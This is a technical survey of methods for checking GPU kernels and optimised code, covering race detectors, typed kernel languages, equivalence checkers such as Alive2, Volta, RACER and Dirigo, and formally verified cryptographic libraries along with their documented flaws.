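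A race also needs only two threads. GPUVerify calls their numbers i and j, which can be any two different thread numbers in the block. If the prover shows that these two threads can't conflict, then no two threads in the block can.

In the sum without its second barrier, thread i writes `s[i]` in the first addition and thread j reads `s[1]` in the second. When i = 1 and j = 0, two different threads access `s[1]`, so there is a race. With the barrier in place, the only possible conflict in the first addition is between thread i's write to `s[i]` and thread j's read of `s[j + 2]`. That requires i = j + 2, which is impossible because i and j are each 0 or 1. Only thread 0 takes part in the second addition, so it can't conflict with another thread. The same argument applies to a step that adds the upper half of 1,024 numbers to the lower half, with 512 in place of 2.

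The remaining threads still matter, because i and j may read values that others wrote before the last barrier. In its simplest mode, GPUVerify allows for this by assuming that a read from memory the threads share could return any value at all. This is safe, but it causes false alarms. Consider the line:

```
out[place[t]] = x[t];
```

If an earlier step gave every thread a different `place`, there is no race. But GPUVerify no longer has the contents of `place`, so it must allow for i and j writing to the same cell. Users can supply the missing fact as an annotation, though Betts and colleagues call this approach "heavy-weight". The tool also needs facts that stay true on every pass through a loop. It tries to infer these automatically but does not always succeed.

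An early version of the tool verified 49 of 70 kernels without help, and no one on the team had seen those kernels before. A later version verified all 162 kernels in the full collection, but some needed annotations written by hand. The first result is a better guide to how the tool would do on new code, although kernels have changed a great deal since then.

GPUVerify's argument also depends on threads coordinating only through barriers, so atomic operations can invalidate it. For example, if threads take numbers from a shared counter, the execution order determines which thread gets which number, and one order no longer represents all the others. In 2014, GPUVerify had only preliminary support for atomic operations and for synchronisation within a warp.

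### Fewer false alarms

Faial, a later tool, reduces a kernel to a description of how its threads access memory, then checks that description for races. Cogumbreiro, Lange and colleagues designed it to handle larger programs and raise fewer false alarms (*Checking Data-Race Freedom of GPU Kernels, Compositionally*). A proof assistant has checked the theory behind the method, but the tool itself could still contain errors.

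Cogumbreiro's *Memory Access Protocols* slides report that Faial had a lower rate of false alarms than GPUVerify or an older tool, PUG, on 227 real kernels. None of the kernels had a race, so the comparison doesn't show how well the tools find real races.

One example in the slides is a kernel to which someone added an outer loop to time an optimisation. The loop has a barrier inside it but none at its end, so a fast thread can start the next pass while a slow one is still finishing the previous one, and the two then race. This race, introduced by the timing loop, corrupts the data and affects the timings.

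Newer kernels also use synchronisation that applies only to nearby threads. For instance, an atomic operation may be valid only within one block, so it can still race with an atomic operation from a thread in another block. GPUMC, a checker that Chakraborty and others presented in 2025, checks for these mistakes as well as ordinary races and partial barriers.

### Copies that run alongside the threads

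Since the Hopper generation, NVIDIA's chips have had a Tensor Memory Accelerator (TMA), which copies tiles between global and shared memory while the threads do other work. GPUVerify's model has only threads and barriers, so it doesn't include the TMA. The TMA also creates a kind of race that experienced GPU programmers have missed.

*Race conditions in persistent kernels*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, describes kernels that load one tile after another into the same shared memory. In simplified form, the correct code is:

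```
int value = tile[t];
fence_proxy_async(space_shared);
__syncthreads();
if (t == 0) tma_load(tile, next_tile);
```

Each thread reads its number and waits at the barrier for the others, and then thread 0 starts the copy that overwrites the tile. The fence on the second line is needed because an ordinary barrier orders the threads only with respect to one another, not with respect to the copy. Without the fence, the new tile can overwrite the old one before an earlier read has taken effect, even though every thread does its read before reaching the barrier.

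The fence has to come before the barrier. It covers only the accesses of the thread that calls it, so thread 0 must wait until every thread has called the fence.

Some of the developers' kernels lacked the fence and occasionally gave wrong outputs. The developers then searched other projects for the same mistake and fixed cases in FBGEMM and torchao, two PyTorch libraries. Most matrix multiplication kernels avoid the problem because the tensor cores read the tile directly and have their own fences. The post begins, "Probably no one really understands CUDA's async proxy", the separate route by which such copies reach memory. The post also expresses uncertainty about whether another step needs a fence, because NVIDIA had included one in old examples and later removed it.

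Compute Sanitizer did not detect the missing fences. Its racecheck tool does detect the opposite mistake for an older type of asynchronous copy, where a thread uses the new data before waiting for the copy to finish. Version 2026.2 added checks for bad addresses in TMA loads, but the release notes up to 2026.3 don't list a check for missing fences. Without such a check, a clean racecheck report is weak evidence that a kernel has no races of this kind.

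### Languages that rule these errors out

A programming language can also reject such code before it runs. In Kuiper, the language in which Martínez and Sorensen's AI agents write verified kernels, a thread needs permission to access a memory cell. In the naive matrix multiplication, all threads share read-only permission for A and B, and each thread has full permission for one cell of C. Two threads can't both hold full permission for the same cell, so the type checker rejects a program where both write to it. The checker also rules out memory errors, unless the programmer uses `admit()`, a command that accepts a claim without proof. Martínez and Sorensen let their agents use `admit()` in early drafts and scanned the finished code to make sure none was left.

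These checks happen before Kuiper produces CUDA code, so they don't slow the kernel down. Martínez and Sorensen report that several matrix multiplications in Kuiper run as fast as their handwritten equivalents, and that some are competitive with cuBLAS. The same is true of safe code in cuTile Rust. So safety doesn't have to make matrix multiplication much slower. There is less evidence for other operations, and Martínez and Sorensen say that most of the kernels their agents wrote in Kuiper could be faster.

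The main drawbacks are extra work and limits on what programmers can write. Kuiper can use a hardware feature only after someone has described its rules in the language, and the developers' trouble with TMA shows how hard it can be to get those rules right. Teams that want to keep writing CUDA can attach proofs to it instead. ProofWright, a system of AI agents, did this and proved memory safety and freedom from races for 74% of KernelBench's Level 1 kernels.

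A kernel can pass all of these checks and still compute the wrong result. If someone replaces `s[t + 2]` with `s[t]` in the sum at the start, threads 0 and 1 double their own numbers, and the total is 6 + 2 = 8. No two threads conflict, every address is valid, every value is written before it is read, and all four threads reach both barriers. All four Compute Sanitizer tools, GPUVerify and Kuiper's basic checks should therefore accept this kernel. In Kuiper, only a specification requiring the result to equal the sum of `x` would rule it out.

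## How can a tool check that optimised code computes the same function?

A kernel with no races or memory errors can still compute the wrong result. To be sure of catching this, a tool has to compare the fast code with a trusted version on every possible input, which requires symbolic reasoning. No method can decide for every pair of programs whether they compute the same function. Practical equivalence checkers therefore accept only certain kinds of code, limit how far they search, or sometimes give no answer.

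### Checking the output instead of the optimiser

The LLVM compiler has about 2.6 million lines of C++, and Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Alive2*, call it impractical to prove them all correct. Translation validation instead uses a separate checker to compare a function before and after each optimisation. The compiler can have bugs as long as the checker catches any that affect the function. Vu and Tan cite a 1998 paper by Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman and a 2000 paper by Necula, who applied the idea to an optimising compiler. STOKE's validator works this way, as does the checker in CryptOpt, a program that searches for fast cryptographic code.

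The approach suits AI-written code. Nobody can prove that a language model always writes correct programs, but a checker can work without any information about the model.

### When "the same" works in only one direction

Compilers often change what a program does, within limits that the programming language sets. Suppose a function returns the result of `x + 1 > x`, where x is a signed 32-bit integer. A compiler might replace the calculation with "true". That would be wrong if addition wraps around, because adding 1 to the largest such integer, 2,147,483,647, would then give −2,147,483,648, making the comparison false.

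In C, however, signed overflow is undefined behaviour, so the C standard sets no requirements for what the program does. The compiled code may return anything for that one input, including "true", so the compiler may make the replacement.

The rule that covers both cases is called refinement. New code refines old code if, for every input I, it can do only things that the old code was allowed to do:

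$$\forall I:\ \text{behaviours}_{\text{new}}(I) \subseteq \text{behaviours}_{\text{old}}(I)$$

Refinement works in one direction only. In *Alive2 Part 1*, Lopes and Regehr give the example of a function that divides x by y and a second version that returns 8888 when y is zero. Division by zero is undefined, so a compiler may turn the first version into the second. It may not do the reverse, because some program might rely on the 8888. *Automated Reasoning About LLVM Optimizations and Undefined Behavior* uses a solver to show that x + x + x, with undefined overflow, may become a multiplication by 3 that wraps around, but not the other way round. If the old code has no undefined or otherwise unpredictable behaviour, refinement means that both versions do the same thing.

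### Alive2 and LLVM's optimisations

Alive2 checks refinement in LLVM's intermediate representation, the language in which LLVM optimises programs before it produces machine code. The tool turns both versions of a function into logical formulas and uses Z3, a general-purpose solver, to search for an input on which refinement fails. It splits the search into smaller checks, such as whether the new code can be undefined where the old code was not, whether the two return different values, and whether they leave memory in different states. If `x + 1` wraps around in the example above, Z3 should return x = 2,147,483,647 as a counterexample.

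Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's unit tests, about 22,000 files. They reported 47 new bugs, of which LLVM's developers had fixed 28 by the time of the paper. The tests had missed these bugs because they usually check only for some expected feature in the output. As Lopes and Regehr explain, a test for turning a division into a bit shift might check only that a shift instruction is there, so a shift by the wrong distance could pass.

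Some of the bugs came from disagreements about what LLVM's language means. The documentation was vague about how `select`, an instruction that picks one of two values, treats the result of an undefined operation. It had at least five possible readings, and different parts of the compiler relied on different ones. As a result, the compiler produced incorrect programs, even though each part could be correct under its own reading. The team contributed eight corrections to the documentation.

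Alive2 can miss bugs, mainly because of loops. It unrolls each loop a fixed number of times and ignores longer runs. If an optimisation makes each pass through a loop handle 32 numbers instead of one, Alive2 has to unroll the original loop 64 times to cover two passes of the new one. It also looks at one function at a time, so it can't check an optimisation that copies one function into another. Each check has a time and memory limit, and floating-point operations, wide integer divisions and complicated memory accesses often make Z3 run out of time.

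Finding bugs this way also depends on having good test programs. The tool described in *High Throughput Formal Methods Assisted Fuzzing for LLVM* (2024) makes random changes to human-written tests and passes the results to Alive2.

Alive2 includes a program that compares any two files in LLVM's representation. A team could use it to check a language model's optimised function against the original, and give any counterexample back to the model. Language models are also starting to help with the proofs, as in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) and *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (2026).

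### Volta and kernels with a fixed pattern of work

GPU kernels need a different kind of checker, because their threads exchange data and their fast versions reorder sums. Alive2 follows floating-point rounding exactly, so it would reject most reordered sums. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026) present Volta in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* and describe it as the first equivalence checker for GPU kernels. Volta treats every fractional number as an exact real number, so reordering a sum does not change its result.

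Their main example compares a simple softmax kernel with the version in FlashAttention, a widely used attention algorithm. FlashAttention goes through the list once, keeping the largest number so far and a running total scaled to it. For a list of two numbers a and b, of which M is the larger, the first outputs of the two kernels are

$$\frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+e^{b}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{e^{a-M}}{e^{a-M}+e^{b-M}}$$

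Multiplying the top and bottom of the second fraction by $e^M$ gives the first, so Volta accepts the two kernels as equivalent. On a real GPU, they can still give different results. If a is 100, its exponential is too large for fp32, so the simple kernel divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN, while the other kernel gives the right answer.

Volta accepts a kernel only if the number of threads, the tensor sizes, every memory address and the outcome of every branch are fixed before the kernel reads its data. Each thread then has a fixed list of instructions. Most matrix multiplications, convolutions and attention kernels meet these conditions. Sorting kernels don't, because their branches depend on how two numbers compare. Volta checks the conditions and stops if a kernel breaks them.

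Driscoll and colleagues prove that the method is sound and complete for kernels of this class. Sound means that if the method finds two outputs equal, they are equal for all real-number inputs, in whatever order the threads run. Complete means that if it finds them unequal, some input produces different results. A proof assistant has checked the key step, that every order of execution leads to the same expressions unless there is a race or a deadlock.

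Completeness also requires a reliable way to tell whether two expressions are equal. The team proves that one exists for equations of the form

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i(x)\,e^{h_i(x)} = 0$$

where $p_i$ and $h_i$ are polynomials and x stands for all the inputs. Suppose the exponents are all different and have no constant terms. One exponential then eventually outgrows the others, so they can't cancel it. The sum can be zero everywhere only if every $p_i$ is zero, and Volta can check that by comparing coefficients. The proof covers neither the maximum in the FlashAttention example nor one exponential inside another, although Volta can handle common cases of both. It doesn't support square roots, so it can't check RMSNorm.

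Volta checked every kernel in its evaluation in less than three minutes. The kernels included seven versions of one that adds up numbers, taken from a well-known tutorial. Volta proved versions 2 to 4 equivalent to the first. It rejected versions 5 to 7 because they contain data races, which arise because the code relies on the threads of a warp running in lockstep.

In practice Volta compares only the first block of one kernel with the first block of the other, and assumes the remaining blocks behave the same way. The last block often has to handle leftover elements, so this assumption can hide mistakes. It also means Volta can't check an optimisation that divides the work among blocks differently.

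### How RACER compares two kernels

Vu and Tan's RACER runs all the blocks and can handle programs that launch several kernels in a row. The user supplies two kernels, the tensor sizes, and the number of blocks and threads. RACER compiles both kernels to PTX and runs them with a symbol in place of each input number, so a multiplication instruction produces an expression such as c·x. At the end, every output cell holds an exact expression. A computer algebra system, a program that manipulates formulas, then subtracts one kernel's expression from the other's and tries to simplify the difference to zero.

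Take two small programs:

```
A: total = x + y
   result = total * total
B: result = x*x + 2*x*y + y*y
```

A produces (x + y)² and B produces x² + 2xy + y². Expanding the first expression makes everything cancel:

$$(x+y)^2 - (x^2+2xy+y^2) = x^2+2xy+y^2-x^2-2xy-y^2 = 0$$

The programs are therefore equivalent for all x and y, and RACER has not had to try a single number.

RACER can also show that two kernels differ, as it does for a real bug from vLLM. Many language models mark a word's position by rotating pairs of numbers. GPT-J models pair neighbouring numbers, while NeoX models pair each number in the first half of a list with its counterpart in the second half. vLLM used the NeoX kernel for GPT-J models. For a list x₀ to x₃, with c and s for the cosine and sine, the first output should be c·x₀ − s·x₁, but the kernel computed c·x₀ − s·x₂. The difference is s·(x₁ − x₂), which equals 1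 when s and x₁ are 1 and x₂ is 0. RACER reports those values as proof that the kernels differ.

Doing the algebra separately for every output cell takes too long. With this approach, a simple softmax on a table of 4 by 64 numbers ran past a limit of 600 seconds. RACER saves time with a method that Vu and Tan call shape reduction. In a matrix multiplication, the expressions for two cells of C have the same form and differ only in which row of A and which column of B they use. RACER proves the two kernels equal at one cell, r. For another cell, c, it looks for a renaming τ of the input symbols that satisfies

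$$e^{a}_{c} = \tau(e^{a}_{r}) \quad\text{and}\quad e^{b}_{c} = \tau(e^{b}_{r})$$

where $e^a$ and $e^b$ are the expressions from the two kernels. If the same renaming works for both, the proof for r also holds for c. In one attention kernel, 16 proofs covered 2,048 output cells, and the checking time fell from 204.9 seconds to 17.4.

The order in which RACER runs threads could also hide a missing barrier. Its scheduler therefore runs every thread up to the next barrier before any continues. It records every read and write and reports conflicting accesses that no barrier separates. Data from an asynchronous copy stays unavailable until the copy has finished. RACER collects atomic additions and combines them later, which is valid because order doesn't affect an exact sum. It does not run kernels that use the old value returned by an atomic operation.

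The algebra system sometimes fails to reduce the difference between two equal expressions to zero, so when a difference remains, RACER evaluates both expressions on exact fractions. A non-zero result proves that the kernels differ, but a result of zero on a few inputs doesn't prove that they are equal. RACER then uses Z3 to search for special inputs, such as the value 0.5 that exposes the faulty hardshrink kernel in attorch. If that fails too, RACER reports "unknown", and a person has to read the kernel and the unresolved expressions. Vu and Tan found six bugs this way.

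### 82 bugs in production kernels

Vu and Tan checked 2,408 kernels from 41 open-source projects and found 82 bugs in 23 libraries. Of these, 76 were previously unknown, and 41 of the 76 have been confirmed. Maintainers have fixed 29 and acknowledged 4, and others have independently validated 8.

RACER proved 1,698 of the kernels (70.5%) equivalent to their references in at least one setting and found no sign of a bug in any other setting. It did not run 499 (20.7%), for reasons such as memory addresses that depend on the data.

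Vu and Tan give four reasons why comparing outputs misses bugs:

- Random tests rarely try the values that matter, such as exactly 0.5 for the hardshrink kernel.
- A kernel can depend on something that the tests never vary, such as the old contents of the output cell in Triton-distributed's sum.
- A test doesn't look at every memory cell that a kernel writes to, so it misses the flash-linear-attention kernel's writes past the end of its output.
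- A wrong formula can cause an error smaller than the tolerance, as in FlagGems' instance normalisation.

The remaining 52 bugs include races, bad reads and plain gaps in the existing tests. In one of attorch's attention kernels, every attention head used the data of head 0. The table shows how many bugs of each kind the other methods could detect:

| Why tests miss the bug | Bugs | Ideal differential tester | Compute Sanitizer | Volta |
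|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare input values | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditions the tests don't vary | 11 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Writes outside the output | 6 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Error below the tolerance | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 52 | 40 | 11 | 6 |
| Total | 82 | 47 | 18 | 9 |

This comparison favours RACER because it includes only bugs that Vu and Tan found while using RACER, so it would leave out any bug that Compute Sanitizer catches and RACER misses. The figures for the ideal tester come from judging each bug rather than from an experiment. They assume a tester that has a correct reference and tries every possible input but, unlike checkasm, doesn't first fill the output with a known value. Volta's total is low partly because it stopped at an unsupported instruction in 41 cases.

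### One output cell, all inputs

A tool can find bugs quickly without checking every output cell. An ordinary test tries one input and compares all the output cells. Dirigo, the tool Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026) present in *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, instead checks one output cell at a time, using Z3 to look for any input that makes the two programs produce different values there. They expected this to work because a faulty kernel usually gets many cells wrong once the input triggers the fault.

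One example is a KernelBench task that adds up 64 numbers, applies GELU and adds a bias. An AI-written kernel stopped a loop one step too early and added only 32 of the numbers. With the benchmark's random inputs, both the right sum and the wrong one are well below zero, where GELU is almost zero, so both outputs are close to the bias. Across 400,000 sampled outputs, the largest difference was 0.0005, well within the tolerance of 0.01. But if all 64 numbers were 1, the result before the bias would be 64 with the reference and 32 with the kernel. A solver that considers all inputs can find such a case by analysing a single output cell.

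Biberstein and colleagues ran Dirigo on 6,988 kernels from Sakana's archive, all of which were written for Level 2 of KernelBench and had passed the benchmark's test. Dirigo found bugs in 600 of them, or 8.6%. It found none in another 3,341 after checking at least five cells. The rest either took too long to check or used features that Dirigo doesn't support. Of the kernels that received a verdict, 15% were faulty. Many of the kernels are near copies of one another, and they date from early 2025, so neither percentage is good evidence about newer models.

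In 226 of the faulty kernels, the bug was a wrong result rather than a race or a memory error. Dirigo exposed 218 of these with the first cell it checked. The rarest bug took 1,289 cells to find, even though Dirigo starts with cells where mistakes are common, such as those that the first and last threads write. Dirigo found 97.3% of all the bugs within two minutes. The team estimates that checking every cell would take less than an hour for 58% of the kernels without known bugs, but about seven years for the slowest.

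Synchronisation mistakes made up 220 of the 600 bugs, while only 4 of RACER's 82 bugs were races. AI-written kernels may be more prone to these mistakes than established libraries, where developers have had more time to find them. The two tools also accept different kinds of code, which could explain some of the difference. Compute Sanitizer flagged 295 of the 600 faulty kernels, so it is worth running first.

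### Random numbers in exact arithmetic

A checker can also avoid most of the algebra by accepting a tiny chance of error. Suppose a kernel should compute (x + y)² but computes x² + y². The difference is 2xy, which is zero only if x or y is zero. In general, if two polynomials differ, their difference has some degree d, here 2. If a program picks each variable at random from a set S and calculates exactly, the chance that it sees no difference is at most

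$$\frac{d}{|S|}$$

When each input is picked from a million whole numbers, the chance that a test misses a difference between the two versions is 2 in a million in this example, and a second independent test reduces it to 4 in a trillion. Ordinary random tests can't offer this guarantee, because they must allow a tolerance for rounding.

The guarantee applies to polynomials and similar functions. It would not help with the hardshrink kernel, which differs from its reference at only two values. Vu and Tan cite Mirage, a superoptimizer for tensor programs, as using a probabilistic check with formal guarantees. Mirage checks programs in its own representation, whereas RACER examines compiled PTX.

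### What an "equivalent" verdict assumes

Volta, RACER and Dirigo all calculate with real numbers, so none can detect a kernel that rounds badly. Programs A and B above are equivalent over the real numbers, but with x at 10,000 and y at −9,999, A returns 1 in fp32 while B returns 0 if the GPU rounds after every operation.

RACER's proofs also hold only for the tensor sizes and launch settings that the user supplied. RACER could prove the naive matrix multiplication correct for 64 by 64 matrices without detecting that the same code leaves cells unfilled at 50 by 50.

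The checker itself may contain mistakes. Alive2's users have to trust its 23,000 lines of C++, the Z3 solver, and the part of LLVM that reads the code. RACER's users have to trust its model of PTX and the templates it uses to recognise functions. For example, the compiler turns a logarithm into a long series of bit operations and multiplications, and RACER replaces that series with log(x).

Accepting only code that a checker can handle may also mean accepting slower code, as it did when Costa and colleagues required a proof for each kernel.

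Finally, these tools depend on the reference being right. In some cases Vu and Tan compared a kernel with itself under different settings, which can't reveal a mistake that occurs under both settings. The NeoX kernel in vLLM correctly implemented the NeoX rotation, so RACER could expose the bug only because the reference used the GPT-J pairing. If the reference had been another NeoX kernel, RACER would have reported the two as equivalent, even though GPT-J models would still have received the wrong rotation.

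## What does formally verified cryptographic code show?

Cryptographic libraries have shipped fast code with machine-checked proofs since about 2017. Like GPU kernels, the inner routines of these libraries run constantly, and specialists tune them for each processor, producing code that few other people can follow. A single wrong bit can sometimes let an attacker work out a secret key, so cryptographers had good reason to want stronger evidence of correctness than reading and testing could provide.

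### Multiplying modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19

Many secure web connections begin with a calculation on Curve25519, which takes thousands of multiplications modulo the prime 2²⁵⁵ − 19. Working modulo a prime means keeping only the remainder after dividing by it. A 64-bit register can't hold a 255-bit number, so fast routines often split each number n into five digits of 51 bits, from n₀ to n₄:

$$n = \sum_{i=0}^{4} 2^{51i}\,n_i$$

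Multiplying two such numbers gives 25 products of digits and a total of up to 510 bits. Dividing that total by the prime would be slow. But 2²⁵⁵ and 19 differ by exactly the prime, so they leave the same remainder, and the program can replace one with the other. If a is the lower 255 bits of the total and b is the rest, then

$$a + 2^{255}b \equiv a + 19b \pmod{2^{255}-19}$$

The same trick works modulo 97, which is 100 − 3. The number 512 is 12 + 100 × 5, so it becomes 12 + 3 × 5 = 27, the correct remainder.

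Five times 51 is 255, so the boundary between a and b falls between two digits, and splitting the total takes no extra work. Each digit also leaves 13 bits of its register empty, so a program can add thousands of digits together before the sum overflows. It eventually has to carry the excess into the next digit, as in school arithmetic.

A missing carry may change the answer only when a digit is almost full. If a routine fails only when one 64-bit word is all ones, a random test has a 1 in 18 quintillion chance of finding the fault. Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2019), in *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic*, collected 26 bugs in cryptographic arithmetic code. Several were mistakes with carries, and two of those were exploitable. A random test has at most about a 1 in 54 million chance of triggering one particular OpenSSL bug. In another library, one of 16,184 repetitive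 lines added a carry to `r1` instead of `r2`.

Such faults reach users. Slides by AWS (2024), Amazon's cloud business, describe a bug in a rarely used path of its Curve25519 code. The bug made a very small share of connections fail. AWS handles 50 million requests per second. If each had a one-in-a-billion chance of triggering a fault, one would fail every 20 seconds on average.

### Three places to put the proof

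Erbsen and colleagues prove a general template correct and generate the fast code from it. In their system, Fiat Cryptography, the template stores a number as a list of pairs, each with a weight and a value. The number 95 could be (16, 5) and (1, 15), because 16 × 5 + 1 × 15 = 95. To multiply two numbers, the template combines every pair of one with every pair of the other, multiplying weights by weights and values by values. The team proved in a few lines that this is correct for any weights, using Coq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof.

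A generator then fills in the weights for a particular prime and processor, computes everything that doesn't depend on the inputs, and prints plain C without loops. It also calculates the range of each variable and proves that none overflows. The team used this one library for about 80 primes.

On an Intel processor, the generated code took 152,195 cycles for a complete Curve25519 multiplication. The best-known unverified C took 168,502, and an unverified assembly version with vector instructions took 154,313. For P-256, another common curve, the generated code took 1,143 cycles for one step, while OpenSSL's handwritten assembly took about 550. Google put the generated code for both curves into Chrome, and Erbsen and colleagues estimated that about half of all HTTPS connections opened by browsers used it. Google kept the P-256 assembly as an option for servers, where speed mattered most and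 engineers could patch bugs quickly.

The proof covered the C code but not its compilation. The team's P-256 code gave wrong answers when first run because the gcc compiler had translated it incorrectly.

In other projects, programmers write the code and its proof together. HACL* is a library in F*, a language whose checker verifies a program against a mathematical specification. Its developers compile it to C, and Firefox and Linux use the result. Vale is a similar tool for assembly. *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody* reports that by 2021 EverCrypt, which combines code from both, could match the speed of hand-tuned OpenSSL. Jasmin is a language that mixes assembly instructions with C-style loops. Its compiler has been proved correct in Coq, so users don't have to trust gcc. Almeida and colleagues used Jasmin for ML-KEM, a new standard for agreeing on secret keys, which should resist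 quantum computers. Their proofs connect the security of the scheme to the assembly that implements it.

Engineers working on AWS's library s2n-bignum write assembly in whatever way is fastest, then use HOL Light, another proof assistant, to prove that the finished machine code computes the right number. The proof relies on a formal description of Arm and x86 instructions and involves no compiler. AWS (2024) credits this approach with "fearless performance optimization" and reports that RSA signing speeds rose by 33% to 86%, depending on key length. Amazon's *Formally verified AES-XTS* describes an encryption routine too complex for manual review to guarantee its correctness. On typical inputs, the proved version ran about as fast as the original or faster.

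### CryptOpt's random mutations

Proofs matter even more when a machine has chosen the instructions. *CryptOpt* (Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, 2023) starts with a list of arithmetic operations, without loops or branches, that Fiat Cryptography has generated. It translates the list into assembly and then makes random changes, either replacing an instruction with another that does the same job or moving an operation to a point where its inputs are ready and nothing has needed its result yet. It times the old and new versions on the real processor and keeps the new one if it is at least as fast.

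The paper's example computes X·(Y + Z) + Z² + Y as a lower and an upper 64-bit word. With the output names changed, the first version ends like this:

```
add   r9, rdx
setc  dl
add   r9, [Y]
mov   [low], r9
setc  r9b
movzx rdx, dl
add   rdx, [rsp]
add   r8, rdx
movzx r9, r9b
add   r8, r9
mov   [high], r8
```

The first line adds two lower words and sets the carry flag if the sum overflows. The third line would overwrite that flag, so `setc` saves it in a register until the program adds the upper words. A single mutation moves the addition of the upper words to just after the first line:

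```
add   rdx, r9
adc   r8, [rsp]
add   rdx, [Y]
mov   [low], rdx
adc   r8, 0
mov   [high], r8
```

The `adc` instruction includes the carry flag in its sum, so the program no longer has to save the flag, and eleven instructions become six. CryptOpt makes 200,000 such attempts per routine. It uses 1,000 on each of 20 random starting points and the rest on the best of them. The finished routines had between 57 and 1,253 instructions. Optimising multiplication and squaring for nine primes took 36 to 70 hours, depending on the machine.

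Only the final program goes to the equivalence checker. Like RACER, the checker runs both programs on symbols instead of numbers. It gives each distinct intermediate value a label and puts the terms of every sum in a standard order, so x + y and y + x get the same label. If the outputs have the same labels, the programs are equivalent. Checking took 0.29 seconds for Curve25519 multiplication and 315 seconds for the slowest routine.

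The team proved the checker correct in Coq. The trusted base, which users must accept without proof, is therefore small and consists mainly of Coq, the statement of what the routine should compute and a formal description of the x86 instructions. Mistakes in the random search don't affect the guarantee. The theorem also states that the routine restores the registers it should and leaves all other memory untouched, which checkasm can only test.

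Across eight processors, CryptOpt's verified code ran on average 1.42 times as fast as gcc's output and 1.19 times as fast as Clang's, but it was slightly slower than gcc's on Curve448, whose routines are long. A complete Curve25519 operation averaged 463,000 cycles with OpenSSL's best hand-tuned version and 478,000 with CryptOpt's code in its place. CryptOpt's code was the fastest on Intel's 12th-generation processor, the newest that Kuepper and colleagues tested. They suspect that hand-tuned versions will catch up once experts adapt them to the new design.

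For the curve that Bitcoin uses, the proved version took 545,000 cycles, compared with 561,000 for the standard library's handwritten assembly. A second search, which started from the library's own C code, found a version that took 538,000 cycles. The checker couldn't yet handle that version, so it has no proof. The proved version is a little over 1% slower than this unproved one.

### SLOTHY and mlkem-native

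SLOTHY starts from assembly that an expert has written to be clear, and mostly changes the order of the instructions. Its developers, Abdulrahman, Becker, Kannwischer and Klein, called their paper *Fast and Clean: Auditable High-Performance Assembly via Constraint Solving*. A simplified example shows why order matters:

```
mul  p, a, b
add  s, s, p
mul  q, c, d
add  s, s, q
```

Suppose a processor starts at most one instruction per cycle, in order, and a product is ready three cycles after its multiplication starts. The first `add` can't start until cycle 4, and the last one can't start until cycle 8. Moving the second `mul` up to the second line lets the last `add` start in cycle 5. Each instruction still does the same thing, but the code no longer finishes one product before it begins the next.

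SLOTHY uses a constraint solver and a description of the processor to search for the best instruction order. It can also overlap successive passes through a loop, so that the program starts one pass before finishing the previous one. A person reading the output then has to keep track of both passes.

*Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (2025) describes how s2n-bignum's engineers connect such output to code that is easier to understand. They first prove a simpler version of the routine correct, then prove that the fast version, started in a matching state, always ends with matching results, so the first proof covers both. This worked for code that SLOTHY had tuned for Arm's Neoverse N1, which has only one multiplication pipeline. It also worked for larger changes the engineers had made, such as replacing ordinary multiplications with vector instructions.

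The open-source project mlkem-native applies SLOTHY to ML-KEM. As Amazon explains, a C frontend contains the high-level logic, and separate backends contain fast subroutines for each type of processor. Maintainers can read the frontend and the clean assembly, but they don't need to read SLOTHY's output, because HOL Light proofs cover all of mlkem-native's Arm and x86 assembly, down to the machine code. AWS's *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale* reports that the library runs 2.08 to 2.78 times as fast as previous implementations on Amazon's Arm processors, and 1.5 to 2 times as fast on x86.

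The library's ML-KEM assembly has stronger guarantees than its C code. In May 2026, AWS (2026) counted 36 HOL Light proofs for the assembly, which cover its results, memory safety and timing. The 191 proofs for the C code cover only memory and type safety. A wrong constant in the C code could pass all of them, so people still need to read and test that code.

### Faults in libraries with proofs

*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reviews nine years of experience with HACL*, which Bhargavan helped to develop. Twice the developers found mistakes in the specifications and had to change code and proofs. More often, users found bugs in the unverified C code, such as the code that handles byte order on platforms the project hadn't tested. This unverified code is only 1,800 lines long, compared with 135,000 lines of generated code.

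Bhargavan's company, Cryspen, also develops libcrux, a newer library written in Rust. Cryspen advertised it as formally verified and offering "the highest level of assurance", according to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026). In November 2025 someone reported a bug in code that stood in for a special processor instruction. The bug corrupted hash values, which led to wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures, according to GitLab's advisory database. Bhargavan admitted introducing it. The proofs did not cover that code, and the modern Arm machines used for testing never ran it.

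In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) of Symbolic Software lists 13 flaws in libcrux and the related library hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code. One of these, a mismatch in byte order between versions for different processors, caused decryption failures in the messenger Signal. In another, a 32-bit message counter returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, so the program reused values that must be unique for the encryption to stay secure. Proofs about the cipher's arithmetic could not have prevented this reuse.

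The other four were in specifications and proofs. ML-KEM stores some numbers in compressed form and expands them again by multiplying by 3,329, dividing by 2ᵈ and rounding to the nearest whole number, where d is the number of bits stored. To round with integer division, a program first adds half the divisor, so the correct formula is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{3329\,x + 2^{d-1}}{2^d} \right\rfloor$$

When expanding values, the specification added 1,664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. The 1,664 is half of 3,329, rounded down, which is the right constant for compression. So with d = 1, the specification expanded 0 to 832. The Rust code used the correct constant, so users got correct answers.

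Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) identifies a real error, a faulty formula that had been in the specification for 18 months. The paper claims that the formula is wrong for every input at each of the five values of d it lists, but for d = 11 the formula agrees with the correct one on about 69% of inputs, including zero.

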